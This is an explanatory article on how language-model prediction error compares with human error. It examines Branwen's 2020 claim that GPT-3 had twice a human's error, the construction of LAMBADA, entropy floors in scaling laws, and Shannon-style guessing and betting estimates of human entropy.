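# How far language-model error compares with human error, on single benchmarks and across all domains

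## The 2020 claim and the measures it uses

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting it to give higher probability to what did come next, and then test it on text they kept out of the training. People also predict text, as when they finish someone else's sentence, so researchers have asked whether people or models predict better, and by how much. The answer particularly interests forecasters of AI progress. A model's prediction error falls fairly regularly as developers use more computing power to train it, and a human score on the same scale would show how much further the error must fall to match that of people.

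In 2020 Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI and statistics, estimated that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had announced that May, made about twice the error of a human. He added that the gap across all domains was probably larger, because his estimate came from a few narrow datasets. Both claims depend on how error is measured, and there are several ways to measure it.

### Measures of prediction error

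The GPT models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019), which introduced GPT-3's predecessor GPT-2, describes the method, byte pair encoding. This method gives frequent strings of characters their own tokens and builds rare strings from smaller pieces. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A common word such as "house" would typically be one token, and an unusual surname three or four.

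Cross-entropy loss is the basic measure. For each token, take the probability that the predictor gave to what actually came next, take minus the logarithm of it, and average over the text:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens, and a lower loss is better. For example, a predictor that gives the right token a probability of 1/4 every time has a loss of log 4, which is 1.39 nats (using natural logarithms) or 2 bits (using base-2 logarithms). One nat is about 1.44 bits.

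Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

PPL = e^L with L in nats, or 2^L with L in bits

For example, a loss of 1.39 nats is a perplexity of 4, as if the predictor were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value.

Perplexity depends on the unit of text. Radford and colleagues handle this by adding up the log-probability of a whole dataset and dividing by whatever unit earlier papers on that dataset had used, often the word. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 20.5 per word, and its tokenizer splits a word into 1.3 tokens on average. The same predictions on the same text then come to a perplexity of about 10 per token. Bits per character removes the problem by dividing the loss by something that every text has:

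BPC = L / (ln 2 × c), with L in nats per token and c the average number of characters in a token

Example: a loss of 1.39 nats per token, at 4 characters a token, is 0.5 bits per character.

Top-1 accuracy ignores probabilities and counts how often the predictor's single best guess is right:

top-1 accuracy = right best guesses / N

Top-1 accuracy is the share of tokens for which a predictor's top guess is correct, so three right out of ten is 30%. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, note that this is easy to collect from people, who cannot write down a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, but that it leaves out the rest of the distribution. If the next word is "cat" and two predictors both rank it first, one at 90% and the other at 20%, both count as correct, but their losses on that word are 0.11 and 1.61 nats.

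The meaning of a statement such as "twice the error" also depends on whether error includes the loss that no predictor could avoid. Text is partly unpredictable, so some loss would remain for any predictor. *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (Brown et al., 1992) expresses this as an inequality in which a model's loss is at least as large as the entropy of the text, and the difference between them measures the model's inaccuracy. The entropy is the floor, and the loss above it is the excess loss. If the floor is 1.0, a person scores 1.1 and a model scores 1.2, the model's loss is 9% higher than the person's, but its excess loss is double. The gap ratio, which is model error divided by human error on the same items, is therefore 1.09 if error means total loss and 2 if it means excess loss.

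### The exchange on LessWrong

The estimate came from a question that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong in 2020. He had been looking at the curves in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, which show the loss falling as models grow, and wondered where a human would be on them. He quoted a passage from Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), which then described GPT-2 as near human level (the current text omits the phrase). Kokotajlo asked whether he was right that he would do about as well as GPT-2 on random internet text, and significantly worse than GPT-3.

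The initial figures, from a presentation by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, were perplexities of 35.8 for GPT-2, 20.5 for GPT-3 and 12 for humans. Branwen traced the citations and objected that the figures come from two different datasets. Those for GPT-2 and GPT-3 are per-word perplexities on the Penn Treebank, an old collection of English text. The human figure is for the One Billion Word Benchmark. In *Estimation of gap between current language models and human performance*, Shen, Oualil and colleagues (2017) extrapolated it from ratings of sentences, without having anyone predict words.

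The text in the two datasets differs. NLP-progress' *Language modeling*, a public record of benchmark results, describes how researchers usually prepare the Penn Treebank: they put every word in lower case, replace numbers with the letter N, remove the remaining punctuation and replace every word outside the 10,000 most frequent with a single marker. The sentences in the One Billion Word Benchmark are shuffled, which, as Radford and colleagues note, destroys all long-range structure. GPT-2's perplexity was 35.76 on the Penn Treebank and 42.16 on One Billion Word. Scores on a single dataset also depend on how its text is prepared. Radford and colleagues used "de-tokenizers", reversible conversions that undo as much of the preparation as possible, and these lowered perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points.

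On the One Billion Word benchmark, GPT-2's perplexity of 42 can be compared with the human figure of 12. OpenAI did not evaluate GPT-3 on this benchmark because a large part of it was in GPT-3's training data. Shlegeris and colleagues later judged the mismatch of datasets in Omohundro's comparison to be a smaller problem than the origin of the human figure, which they considered fatal.

Branwen then looked for a dataset with scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and humans, and found only LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage. Its builders kept only passages where independent readers had supplied the right word. GPT-2's perplexity on it was 8.6. GPT-3's was 3.0 zero-shot (with no worked examples) and 1.92 few-shot (with some solved passages placed before the question). His only source for the human score was OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the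 post that announced GPT-2. A table in the post lists human perplexity on LAMBADA as "~1–2", but the post names no study for that figure. The same table lists human perplexity on the Penn Treebank and both WikiText datasets as "unknown".

Branwen pointed out that the human range had no source, guessed that OpenAI's staff had inferred it from the way the dataset was built, and thought the true value was much nearer 1 than 2. He concluded that GPT-3 "continues to have somewhere around twice the absolute error of a human". A reader replied that a factor of two was not much, considering how far the GPT models had already come. Branwen answered that the factor was probably a lower bound, because these datasets "tend to be fairly narrow by design", and that he would guess more than two "across all domains globally". A footnote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* repeats the estimate of twice the error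 but not the remark about a lower bound.

### What "twice" amounts to on LAMBADA

Nobody in the exchange showed a calculation that gives a ratio of two. If human perplexity could be anywhere between 1 and 2, the available numbers allow almost any ratio, and the ratio also depends on whether loss or perplexity is used. The table divides GPT-3's score by three possible human scores, all in or near the range that Branwen thought likely.

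| Assumed human perplexity | Ratio of losses, few-shot | Ratio of perplexities, few-shot | Ratio of losses, zero-shot | Ratio of perplexities, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 1.1 | 6.8 | 1.7 | 11.5 | 2.7 |

If human perplexity is at the upper end of OpenAI's range, few-shot GPT-3 is slightly better than a person. If it is 1.1, which is closer to what Branwen believed, GPT-3's loss is nearly seven times the human loss. GPT-3's few-shot perplexity is 1.92 and human perplexity cannot go below 1, so the ratio between them is at most 1.92. That ratio may be where "around twice" came from, but a human perplexity of 1 means a human loss of zero, which would make GPT-3 infinitely worse when the losses are compared.

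The few-shot columns give the fairer comparison with people. Radford and colleagues found that most of GPT-2's mistakes on LAMBADA were valid continuations of the sentence but not valid last words. A person who takes the test knows that the last word is wanted, but a zero-shot prompt has no examples to show the model this, which causes part of its zero-shot loss.

Subtracting an entropy floor changes the ratio again. If human perplexity is 1.5, a loss of 0.41 nats, the ratio of GPT-3's few-shot loss to human loss is 1.6 with a floor of zero. The ratio of excess losses is 2.2 with a floor of 0.2 nats and 3.3 with a floor of 0.3 nats. No one has measured the floor for LAMBADA. Comparing error rates instead gives a ratio of at least 2.7, since GPT-3 got 86.4% of the last words right with examples and OpenAI's table lists human accuracy as "95%+", again without a source.

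So "twice" was a judgment about an unsourced range, and Branwen did present it as a best guess. It became more definite when he used it. To estimate when a model would reach human level, he moved the factor from LAMBADA to web text and from an unspecified "error" to the loss: GPT-3's loss on web text was about 1.73, so the human loss would be about 0.86. He then took the curve that OpenAI had fitted to its models,

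loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048), with C the training compute in petaflop/s-days (3,640 for GPT-3)

and solved it for a loss of 0.86. The answer was 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. If the largest training runs went on doubling every 3.4 months, he reckoned, that would come in about 2027, which he thought a little unlikely. If progress came only from the falling cost of a fixed level of performance, it would be 2038. In the footnote he called the extrapolation irresponsible. The factor of two matters a great deal in it, because the curve is so flat that a human loss of 1.5 in place of 0.86 would need only about 20 times GPT-3's compute.

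### The rival answer

Another participant in the thread reached the opposite conclusion using bits per character. This participant read GPT-3's 1.73 as nats per token, divided by ln 2 to get 2.5 bits per token, and then divided by 4, the average number of characters per token in their own experiments with the tokenizer, to get 0.62 bits per character. The paper they consulted gave published estimates for people and printed English that put a lower bound somewhere between 0.65 and 1.10 bits per character, and their own guess was 0.8 to 1.0. They concluded that GPT-3 was "probably already well into the superhuman realm".

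The arithmetic is right, but GPT-3's score is only slightly below the human range. At 3.8 characters per token it would be 0.66, above the range's lower end of 0.65, although raising it above 0.8 would take fewer than about 3.1 characters per token. The 1.73 figure is a point on OpenAI's fitted curve for its own mixture of mostly web text, whereas the human range is for printed English. The comparison tells us something about people only if the range describes how well people predict. If it instead bounds the entropy of English itself, then by the inequality in Brown et al. no predictor could score below it on the same text, and a score of 0.62 would only show that the texts differ or that the bound is wrong.

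Even so, the conversion shows that Branwen's two figures for human performance cannot both hold for the same kind of text. A human loss of 0.86 nats per token, at 4 characters per token, is 0.31 bits per character. In the body of *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character, in a passage whose numbers he describes as illustrative. The second figure is more than twice the first and slightly worse than the 0.62 for GPT-3.

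The essay probably also overstates the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3 by mixing units. It says GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss on web text, from 3.3 to 1.73. The 3.3 is in bits, since it is the base-2 logarithm of a perplexity of 10. In nats, GPT-2's loss was 2.3, so if the 1.73 is in nats, the loss fell by about a quarter.

Kokotajlo wrote that he had not expected the question to be so controversial. The evidence in the thread could not settle it, because no one had yet cited a study in which people and GPT-3 predicted the same text under the same scoring.

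### What each side inferred about general ability

The participants cared about text prediction because of what it might imply for intelligence in general, and they disagreed about those implications as well as the numbers.

Branwen's view rests on what he calls the pretraining thesis. It holds that a model first learns easy patterns, such as the frequency of letters, then spelling, then which words go together. The remaining loss comes from things that take understanding to predict, such as who in the story is still alive, whether ice cream melts in a freezer, or where an argument is heading. On this view, the last fractions of a bit are the most valuable, and a model that predicted every text as well as a person could not be said to lack understanding. He wrote that such a model could replace people in any text-writing job. He therefore took the remaining factor-of-two gap between GPT-3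 and people to explain what the model still could not do, and used the compute needed to close the gap to estimate roughly when human-level AI would arrive.

Kokotajlo drew the opposite conclusion from the possibility that GPT-3 was already ahead. If a model could beat people at prediction and still be so far from them in other respects, then prediction mattered less than he had thought, so he moved his expected date for advanced AI somewhat later. The participant who gave the rival answer suggested that much of the unpredictability in text lies in small, frequent patterns, which GPT-3 could predict better than people because people ignore patterns that carry little of what they care about. In a related discussion, another commenter gave the example of guessing whether a writer will use "that's" or "that is".

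Branwen's own figures support the objection. He estimates that always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", rather than guessing at random, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, and that fixing later errors of sense lowers it by less than 0.0001. Suppose one token in a thousand requires real reasoning, and a person gives the right one a probability of 90% while the model gives it 10%. The model's loss is then 2.2 nats higher than the person's on that token, which adds 0.0022 nats to its average. If the model's loss is 0.003 nats lower on each of the other tokens, because it better predicts punctuation or an author's habits, its average loss is still lower than the person's. A model can therefore have a better average loss than a person and reason much worse. The pretraining thesis requires the model to match people on the rare tokens too, and the average cannot show whether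 it does.

### Two readings of "all domains"

Branwen did not say what he meant by a domain, and the thread shows two things that he could have meant.

On one reading, domains are kinds of text, such as news, novels, source code, court judgments, chat messages and pages in Swahili. The task is always to predict what comes next, and the measure is always the loss. This reading is the closest to his words, since he was talking about datasets for text prediction and went on to talk about reducing the loss. Testing the claim under this reading would require people and a model to predict samples of each kind of text.

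On the other reading, domains are kinds of task, such as answering a medical question, proving a theorem, repairing a program or drafting a contract. This reading makes the claim interesting to someone who wants to know when AI will do what people do, and the pretraining thesis connects next-token prediction to these tasks. But loss can't be used to compare error on them, because a person drafting a contract gives no probabilities for the next token. Error has to be measured another way, such as by the share of wrong answers or of work that an expert rejects.

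Either way a general gap is an average of gap ratios:

G = Σ w(d) × [model error in d / human error in d]

The sum runs over a stated list of domains d, with weights w(d) that add up to 1. In these terms, Branwen claimed that G is greater than two. He gave no list or weights, and the two readings require different ones. The readings can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same system: a model may predict the wording of court judgments better than any lawyer and still draft a contract that a lawyer would have to rewrite.

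## When a gap on a few datasets bounds the gap on all

Branwen's step from a few datasets to all domains has three premises:

1. On the datasets that allow a comparison, GPT-3 makes about twice the error of a person.
2. Those datasets are narrow.
3. Compared with people, GPT-3 does worse on the material that narrow datasets leave out.

Together, these premises imply a ratio above two across all domains. The conclusion depends on the premise about the missing material, which Branwen did not state. He claimed only that two was "probably" a lower bound, so that premise has to hold on average but not in every domain.

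### The condition for a lower bound

Suppose we pick a domain at random, with probability equal to its weight. Let g be the gap in that domain, and let s be 1 if the domain has a benchmark and 0 if not. Let E[ ] be the weighted average over all domains. Then E[g] is the general gap, and E[s] is the share of domains, by weight, that have a benchmark. The average gap on the benchmarked domains is E[s × g] / E[s], because multiplying by s removes the domains without a benchmark from the sum.

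The covariance of s and g is, by definition,

Cov(s, g) = E[s × g] − E[s] × E[g]

and dividing both sides by E[s] gives

average gap on benchmarked domains − general gap = Cov(s, g) / E[s]

The benchmark average is a lower bound only if the right-hand side is negative or zero. Branwen's conclusion that the general gap is larger requires the right-hand side to be negative, meaning benchmarked domains have smaller gaps than the rest.

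For example, suppose there are 100 domains of equal weight, and five have benchmarks with an average gap of 2. If the other 95 have an average gap of 3, the general gap is 2.95 and the benchmarks understate it by 0.95. If the other 95 have an average gap of 1.2, the general gap is 1.24 and the same five benchmark results overstate it by 0.76.

A weak relationship between s and g is enough to cause a large error when benchmarks cover little of the population. If p is the share of domains with a benchmark, ρ the correlation between s and g, and σ the standard deviation of g, the same formula becomes

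average gap on benchmarked domains − general gap = ρ × σ × √((1 − p) / p)

If benchmarks cover 1% of domains, the square root is about 10. A correlation of 0.1 then puts the benchmark average one standard deviation above the general gap, and a correlation of -0.1 puts it one standard deviation below.

Narrow tests can either overstate or understate the general gap. A test consisting only of long multiplication would be as narrow as LAMBADA, and a language model of 2020 would have done much worse on it than a person with a pencil. An average over tests like that would overstate the general gap. Using only a few datasets also adds sampling error, which can make the measured gap too large or too small.

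The formula also applies within a single dataset. Let s mark the items that the builders kept, and let g be the model's error on an item minus the human error. A dataset can then misrepresent even its own domain if the rule for keeping items is related to whether models or humans get them right.

### What benchmarks leave out

The best case for Branwen's missing premise is that benchmark builders prefer short items with one right answer that a program can mark. LAMBADA's passages average 75 tokens, and only the exact missing word counts as correct. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) explain in *The LAMBADA dataset* that they could not afford the several extra people per passage needed to judge other plausible words. Such a test cannot show whether a model loses track of a long document. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen himself calls GPT-3's narrow context window, the amount of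 text it can take into account at once, a severe limitation. The gap could well be larger on book-length text.

Benchmarks also tend to resemble the training data. In OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), most of the tests are in English, as were 93% of the words in the training data. When GPT-3 translated from Romanian into English after seeing worked examples, it scored 39.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, against 39.9 for the best system trained specifically to translate. From English into Romanian, it scored 21.0 against 38.5. These comparisons are with other programs, not people, and OpenAI suggests that a tokenizer built for English may have contributed to the lower score. But they show how much a model's error can grow outside the kind of material that dominates its training data.

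Some test items may be in the training data. OpenAI found that a significant minority of LAMBADA appeared to be in GPT-3's training data, though its analysis suggested that this barely affected the score.

Branwen's essay also gives a reason why the benchmark gap might instead overstate the gap in ability. He thought that standard benchmarks missed most of what was impressive about GPT-3, such as its poems and jokes, and that bad prompts and the tokenizer had lowered its scores. If he was right, part of the measured gap came from how people tested the model.

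### How LAMBADA's builders chose its passages

LAMBADA matters most here because the factor of two comes from it alone. Paperno and colleagues took 5,325 unpublished novels, set half aside for training models, and cut passages from the rest. Each passage had a few sentences of context followed by a final sentence. They then selected passages in two stages.

In the first stage, they ran four simple language models on every passage. If any of the four gave the missing word a probability of 0.00175 or more (about 1 in 570), they threw the passage out as probably too easy.

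In the second stage, they showed a random sample of the remaining passages to paid readers online. One reader saw the whole passage and guessed the word. If the guess was right, a second reader did the same. If that guess was also right, up to ten more readers saw only the final sentence and had three guesses each. The passage went into the dataset only if none of them found the word. About 1 passage in 25 survived this stage.

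The first reader failed on 84–86% of the passages. OpenAI lists human accuracy on the finished dataset as "95%+". If that figure is right, the readers' selection cut human error from about 85% to 5% or less. Paperno and colleagues tested an LSTM, a kind of neural network that was common at the time, and it got none of LAMBADA's words right. Its error rate of 100% is at least 20 times the human rate that OpenAI lists. Before the selection, even a model that got every word wrong would have had a gap ratio of only about 1.2.

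The reader results also cast doubt on the 95%. The second reader, who saw only passages that the first had solved, was right on between 50% and 62% of them. A third reader would probably do better than that on passages that two people had already solved, but these rates don't imply 95%. The last step also removed some of the easiest passages, those with words that people could guess from one sentence. If the true human figure were 60%, the LSTM's ratio would be 2.5 instead of 20.

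Using models to select the passages also raises the ratio. As a control, Paperno and colleagues drew 5,000 unfiltered passages in the same format from the same novels. The LSTM got 21.9% of these right, with a perplexity of 149, compared with 5,357 on LAMBADA. They acknowledge that standard language models are "bound to fail on it by design".

GPT-3 is much stronger than the four models in the filter, so the filter must have affected it less. The readers' selection even made the answer easier to find for a model that can use the whole passage, because the missing word appears in the context in more than 80% of LAMBADA's passages, compared with less than 15% of those shown to readers. Both GPT-3 and people therefore do better on LAMBADA than they would on ordinary passages. But when human error is close to zero, even a small model error gives a large ratio of model error to human error. Nobody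 asked readers to guess the control passages, so the ratio on ordinary text from the same novels remains unknown.

### Bowman's argument about tests built on failure

Other benchmarks from the period have similar filters. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the best ending to a story or a set of instructions, and its builders looked for items that were hard for models and easy for people. People got 95.6% right and GPT-3 got 79.3%, so GPT-3's error rate was 4.7 times the human rate. GPT-3 got 11.4% wrong on the Winograd schemas, a set of 273 questions about what a pronoun refers to, and 22.3% wrong on Winogrande, a larger set of such questions selected to be hard for models. OpenAI notes that some of the Winograd questions may have been in the training data, so the selection may not explain the whole difference.

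Bowman (2021) argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that, for any model that makes mistakes, test writers can build a test on which it scores zero by keeping only the examples it gets wrong. Similar models will also score badly on that test. We can learn almost nothing from these scores about how often the models fail on other material.

Bowman then applies the argument to people. Annotators often disagree because a question calls for a subjective judgment, so even a careful annotator will sometimes differ from the majority and be marked wrong. Someone could collect those cases into a test on which that annotator scores zero. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on tests built this way are meaningless as measures of ability. He adds in a footnote that filtering with weak models, as LAMBADA did, doesn't guarantee that stronger models score zero, but can still distort absolute scores by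 any amount.

He adds that published gaps are often out of date. In ten randomly chosen papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference, the median lag between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. In one of his examples, a 2017 system scored 39 out of 100 on reading-comprehension questions that researchers had altered to mislead it, and a 2019 system scored 69 on the same questions. Gaps collected from the literature therefore tend to come from older models and overstate the current gap.

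Bowman accepts that hype is also a problem. His argument shows that whether a benchmark overstates or understates the gap depends on how its builders chose the items. LAMBADA's builders chose passages that people could solve and simple models could not, which raises the ratio. The passages are also short, which probably lowers it. A ratio from this dataset is therefore weak evidence for a lower bound.

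### The entropy floor

Even if the items were a fair sample, the ratio would depend on how predictable the text is. Call the entropy floor H, the model's excess loss m and the human excess loss h. The ratio of total losses is

R = (H + m) / (H + h)

Suppose m is 0.4 and h is 0.1, so that the model's excess loss is four times the human one:

| Entropy floor | Model's total loss | Human total loss | Ratio of total losses | Ratio of excess losses |
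|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.14 | 4 |

The model's error and the human's are the same in every row. Only the text becomes less predictable, which adds the same amount to both losses and brings their ratio closer to 1. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, makes the same point with a thought experiment. Adding random tokens to every text would raise every model's loss by a constant, so the distance from this noise floor would be a more meaningful measure than the loss itself.

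Two readers had found the right word in each LAMBADA passage, so the floor must be low for most of them. Ordinary web text is less predictable. If error means total loss, the ratio should be higher on LAMBADA than on web text, other things being equal. Branwen assumed the reverse. His claim could still be true of excess loss, but testing it would require estimating the floor for each kind of text.

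Models predict some kinds of text much better than others. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) report in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* the loss of their model Chinchilla on 19 kinds of text. It ranges from 0.34 bits per byte (roughly, per character) on computer code to 1.11 on generated mathematics problems, with 0.48 on court opinions and 0.87 on film subtitles. These figures combine the floor with the model's own error, so subtitles may be harder for anyone to predict than court opinions, or Chinchilla may be worse at them.

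### The compute needed to halve GPT-3's loss

The floor matters even more for Branwen's calculation that reaching human level would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. The curve he used has an exponent of −0.048 and no floor. On this curve, the loss keeps falling towards zero as compute increases, and each halving takes the same multiple of compute, 2^(1/0.048), or about 1.9 million. (Branwen's figure is slightly higher because he rounded the losses.) The result is also sensitive to the exponent. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives 0.050 and 0.054 for a similar curve, and with these a halving takes about 1 million and 380,000 times the compute, respectively.

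That paper also warns about extending the curve. The trend must eventually level off, because natural language has some entropy. Two of the paper's trends also contradict each other at large scale. The loss predicted from compute falls below what the amount of training data should allow at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. The paper treats these values as highly uncertain, but suggests that 1.7 might be a rough estimate of the entropy of language. GPT-3 was already close to that point, with 3,640 petaflop/s-days and a loss of about 1.73, and Branwen extended the curve far beyond it.

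Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a curve with a floor to more than 400 models:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which they interpret as the entropy of natural text and estimate at 1.69. The other two terms are the excess loss from the model's limited size and limited training.

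*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 data points from a published figure and repeated the fit. The new fit gave a floor of 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. One of the original study's lead authors later confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The next table applies both curves to a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens.

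| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, nats per token | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Predicted loss of GPT-3 | 1.98 | 2.01 |
| Predicted excess loss of GPT-3 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Highest possible ratio of GPT-3's total loss to any other predictor's | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Compute needed to halve the excess, relative to GPT-3 | 36 times | 30 times |

Half of GPT-3's predicted loss would be about 1.0, far below both floors. If either curve is right, neither a person nor a model with any amount of compute could reach that loss on this kind of text. The predicted losses differ from Branwen's 1.73 because Hoffmann and colleagues used their own training data, but the same problem arises for any dataset with a floor above half of GPT-3's loss.

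If "twice the error" is to mean anything on web text, halving the excess loss is a more reasonable target. This takes 30 to 36 times GPT-3's compute, if developers split it optimally between model size and data.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists GPT-3's training compute as 3.14 × 10^23 operations, so 2.2 million times as much is about 7 × 10^29. The largest model in that paper, Google's PaLM, took 2.5 × 10^24, or eight times GPT-3's compute. If the compute of the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, as in Branwen's faster scenario, it would have grown more than a hundredfold in the two years between GPT-3 and PaLM and would have reached 2.2 million times GPT-3's in late 2026. Developers have trained larger models since PaLM, but none has reported a run near 7 × 10^29 operations. Halving the excess takes about 10^25 operations, roughly four times PaLM's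 compute.

The floor is uncertain because it comes from extending a curve to infinite model size and data. The models behind these fits had at most about 16 billion parameters, so even GPT-3 lies well outside their range. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for curves that fit the data at least as well as the one the standard procedure finds. At 300 times the largest training run, these curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. The figures of 30 and 36 could therefore be wrong by a large factor, and an extrapolation over a factor of 2.2 million deserves very little confidence.

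Researchers still generally use a curve with a floor. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) supports Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on how to divide compute between model size and data, but this does not confirm their value for the floor. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) lists several alternative formulas but keeps theirs, and notes that at a large enough scale the floor makes up almost all of the loss. The ratio of total losses between any two good predictors will then be close to 1, however much they differ in skill.

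### How the weights can change the answer

The general gap also depends on how heavily each domain is weighted. Suppose there are only two kinds of text. On the first, the model's loss is 1.0 and the human loss is 1.5. On the second, the model's loss is 3.0 and the human loss is 1.0.

| Weights | Model's mean loss | Human mean loss | Ratio of mean losses | Mean of the two ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
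| 90% and 10% | 1.20 | 1.45 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 85% and 15% | 1.30 | 1.43 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| 50% and 50% | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1.83 |

The model is better than people overall if 90% of the text is of the kind it predicts well, and worse if the two kinds count equally, even though the measurements for each domain are the same. In the middle row, the model comes out ahead when the losses are averaged before dividing, but slightly behind when the ratios are averaged.

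Real gaps vary enough between datasets for this to matter. Hoffmann and colleagues give no human scores for their kinds of text, but on 16 of them they list losses for both Chinchilla and another model, Jurassic-1. Jurassic-1's loss is 1.62 times Chinchilla's on old books from Project Gutenberg but only 0.84 times on technical chat. The plain average of the 16 ratios is 1.08. Chinchilla would therefore seem far ahead in a test on books alone but behind in a test on chat alone.

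No set of weights for "all text" is obviously right. In the collection that Hoffmann and colleagues used for training, computer code makes up 29% of the stored data but only 4% of the training text. Their main set of general web pages makes up 18% of the stored data and 45% of the training text. Either set of percentages could serve as weights, and so could the time people spend reading each kind of text.

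Whether a measured gap is a lower bound can also depend on the choice of weights. Suppose three kinds of text have gap ratios of 1, 2 and 4, and only the second has a benchmark. If their weights are 70%, 20% and 10%, the general gap is 1.5, so the benchmark's gap of 2 overstates it. Reversing the weights raises the general gap to 3.3, which makes 2 a lower bound.

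## Guessing games and rating studies that estimate human error

Calculating a gap ratio requires a figure for human error, but people cannot state a probability for every possible token. Researchers have therefore asked people to predict single letters, and estimated their loss from how many guesses they needed or how they bet. One team asked people to rate sentences instead.

### Shannon's guessing game

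Claude Shannon's 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* introduced a guessing game to estimate the entropy of English. The text uses 27 symbols, the letters A to Z and the space. A player reads the text up to some point and guesses the next letter until they get it right. Shannon took his passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and let the player use a dictionary and tables of letter frequencies. With the previous 100 letters in view, the player guessed the next letter on the first try in 80 of 100 passages, and on the second try in 7 more.

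Let q(i) be the share of letters that the player finds on guess number i. Shannon showed that the entropy F of the next letter, given the letters already seen, lies between two sums:

Σ i × [q(i) − q(i+1)] × log2 i ≤ F ≤ −Σ q(i) × log2 q(i)

For example, suppose a player guesses correctly on the first try 80% of the time and on the second try the other 20%. The upper bound is −(0.8 × log2 0.8 + 0.2 × log2 0.2), or 0.72 bits. The lower bound is 2 × 0.2 × log2 2, or 0.4 bits.

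Two different texts would produce this record. In one, every letter has a likely candidate at 80% and an alternative at 20%, and the entropy is 0.72 bits per letter. In the other, 60% of the letters are certain, and each of the rest is equally likely to be either of two letters. The player's first guess is right for all of the certain letters and half of the others, which also makes 80%, but the entropy is only 0.4 bits per letter. Guess counts cannot distinguish the two cases because they do not record how sure the player was.

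Shannon's upper and lower bounds were 1.3 and 0.6 bits per character with 100 letters known. He proved the lower bound only for an ideal player, who always guesses in the best possible order, though rough calculations persuaded him that it also held for people. The sampling error is large. His upper bound rises from 1.7 bits with 13 letters known to 2.1 with 14, although extra context cannot make the next letter less predictable. Mahoney, a computer scientist at the Florida Institute of Technology, recalculated the 100-letter upper bound from the same guesses and got 1.24 bits from the raw counts and 1.43 after averaging the small ones.

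The upper bound can overstate or understate the player's own loss. It is the loss of someone who gives the first guess the same probability every time, whether the next letter is the U after a Q or the start of a new sentence. Real players know when they are sure, so their loss should be lower. But the formula uses the shares observed afterwards as its probabilities, so it leaves out any loss from the player's overconfidence.

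Mahoney's results show how large the first effect can be. He had a compression program play the game on 731,000 characters of text. The program's true loss was 2.06 bits per character, and its guesses gave a lower bound of 1.42 and an upper bound of 2.45. If the upper bound overstates human loss by the same proportion, dividing a model's true loss by that bound gives a ratio about 16% too low, which favours the model.

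### Betting on the next letter

Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, replaced guesses with bets. At each letter, the bettor divides all of his or her capital among the 27 symbols, and the stake on the correct symbol pays 27 for 1. If the bettor starts with one unit, the capital after n letters is

S = 27^n × b(1) × b(2) × … × b(n)

where b(k) is the fraction of capital on the correct symbol at step k. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

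loss = −(1/n) × Σ log2 b(k) = log2 27 − (1/n) × log2 S

This is the cross-entropy formula used for models, with fractions of capital in place of probabilities.

The fractions can stand for the bettor's probability estimates because capital grows fastest in the long run when the bets match the true probabilities, so a bettor who wants the most growth should bet according to his or her beliefs. Suppose the next letter is E with a probability of 80% and A with a probability of 20%. Staking 80% on E and 20% on A multiplies the capital by a geometric average of 16.4 per letter. Staking 95% and 5% multiplies it by only 14.2, and staking everything on E loses all of it the first time an A appears.

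Twelve students and professors at Stanford bet on 75 characters from the same Jefferson biography. They had the whole book up to that point and spent five hours each on average. *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019) gives the twelve people's scores as 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character. The average was 1.59. Two other people bet on 220 characters from a psychology book and scored 1.26 and 1.30. A committee that combined the twelve people's bets scored 1.25, better than any of them alone. *On the entropy of the Malay language* (1981), which repeated the experiment in Malay, also found that committees can beat individuals.

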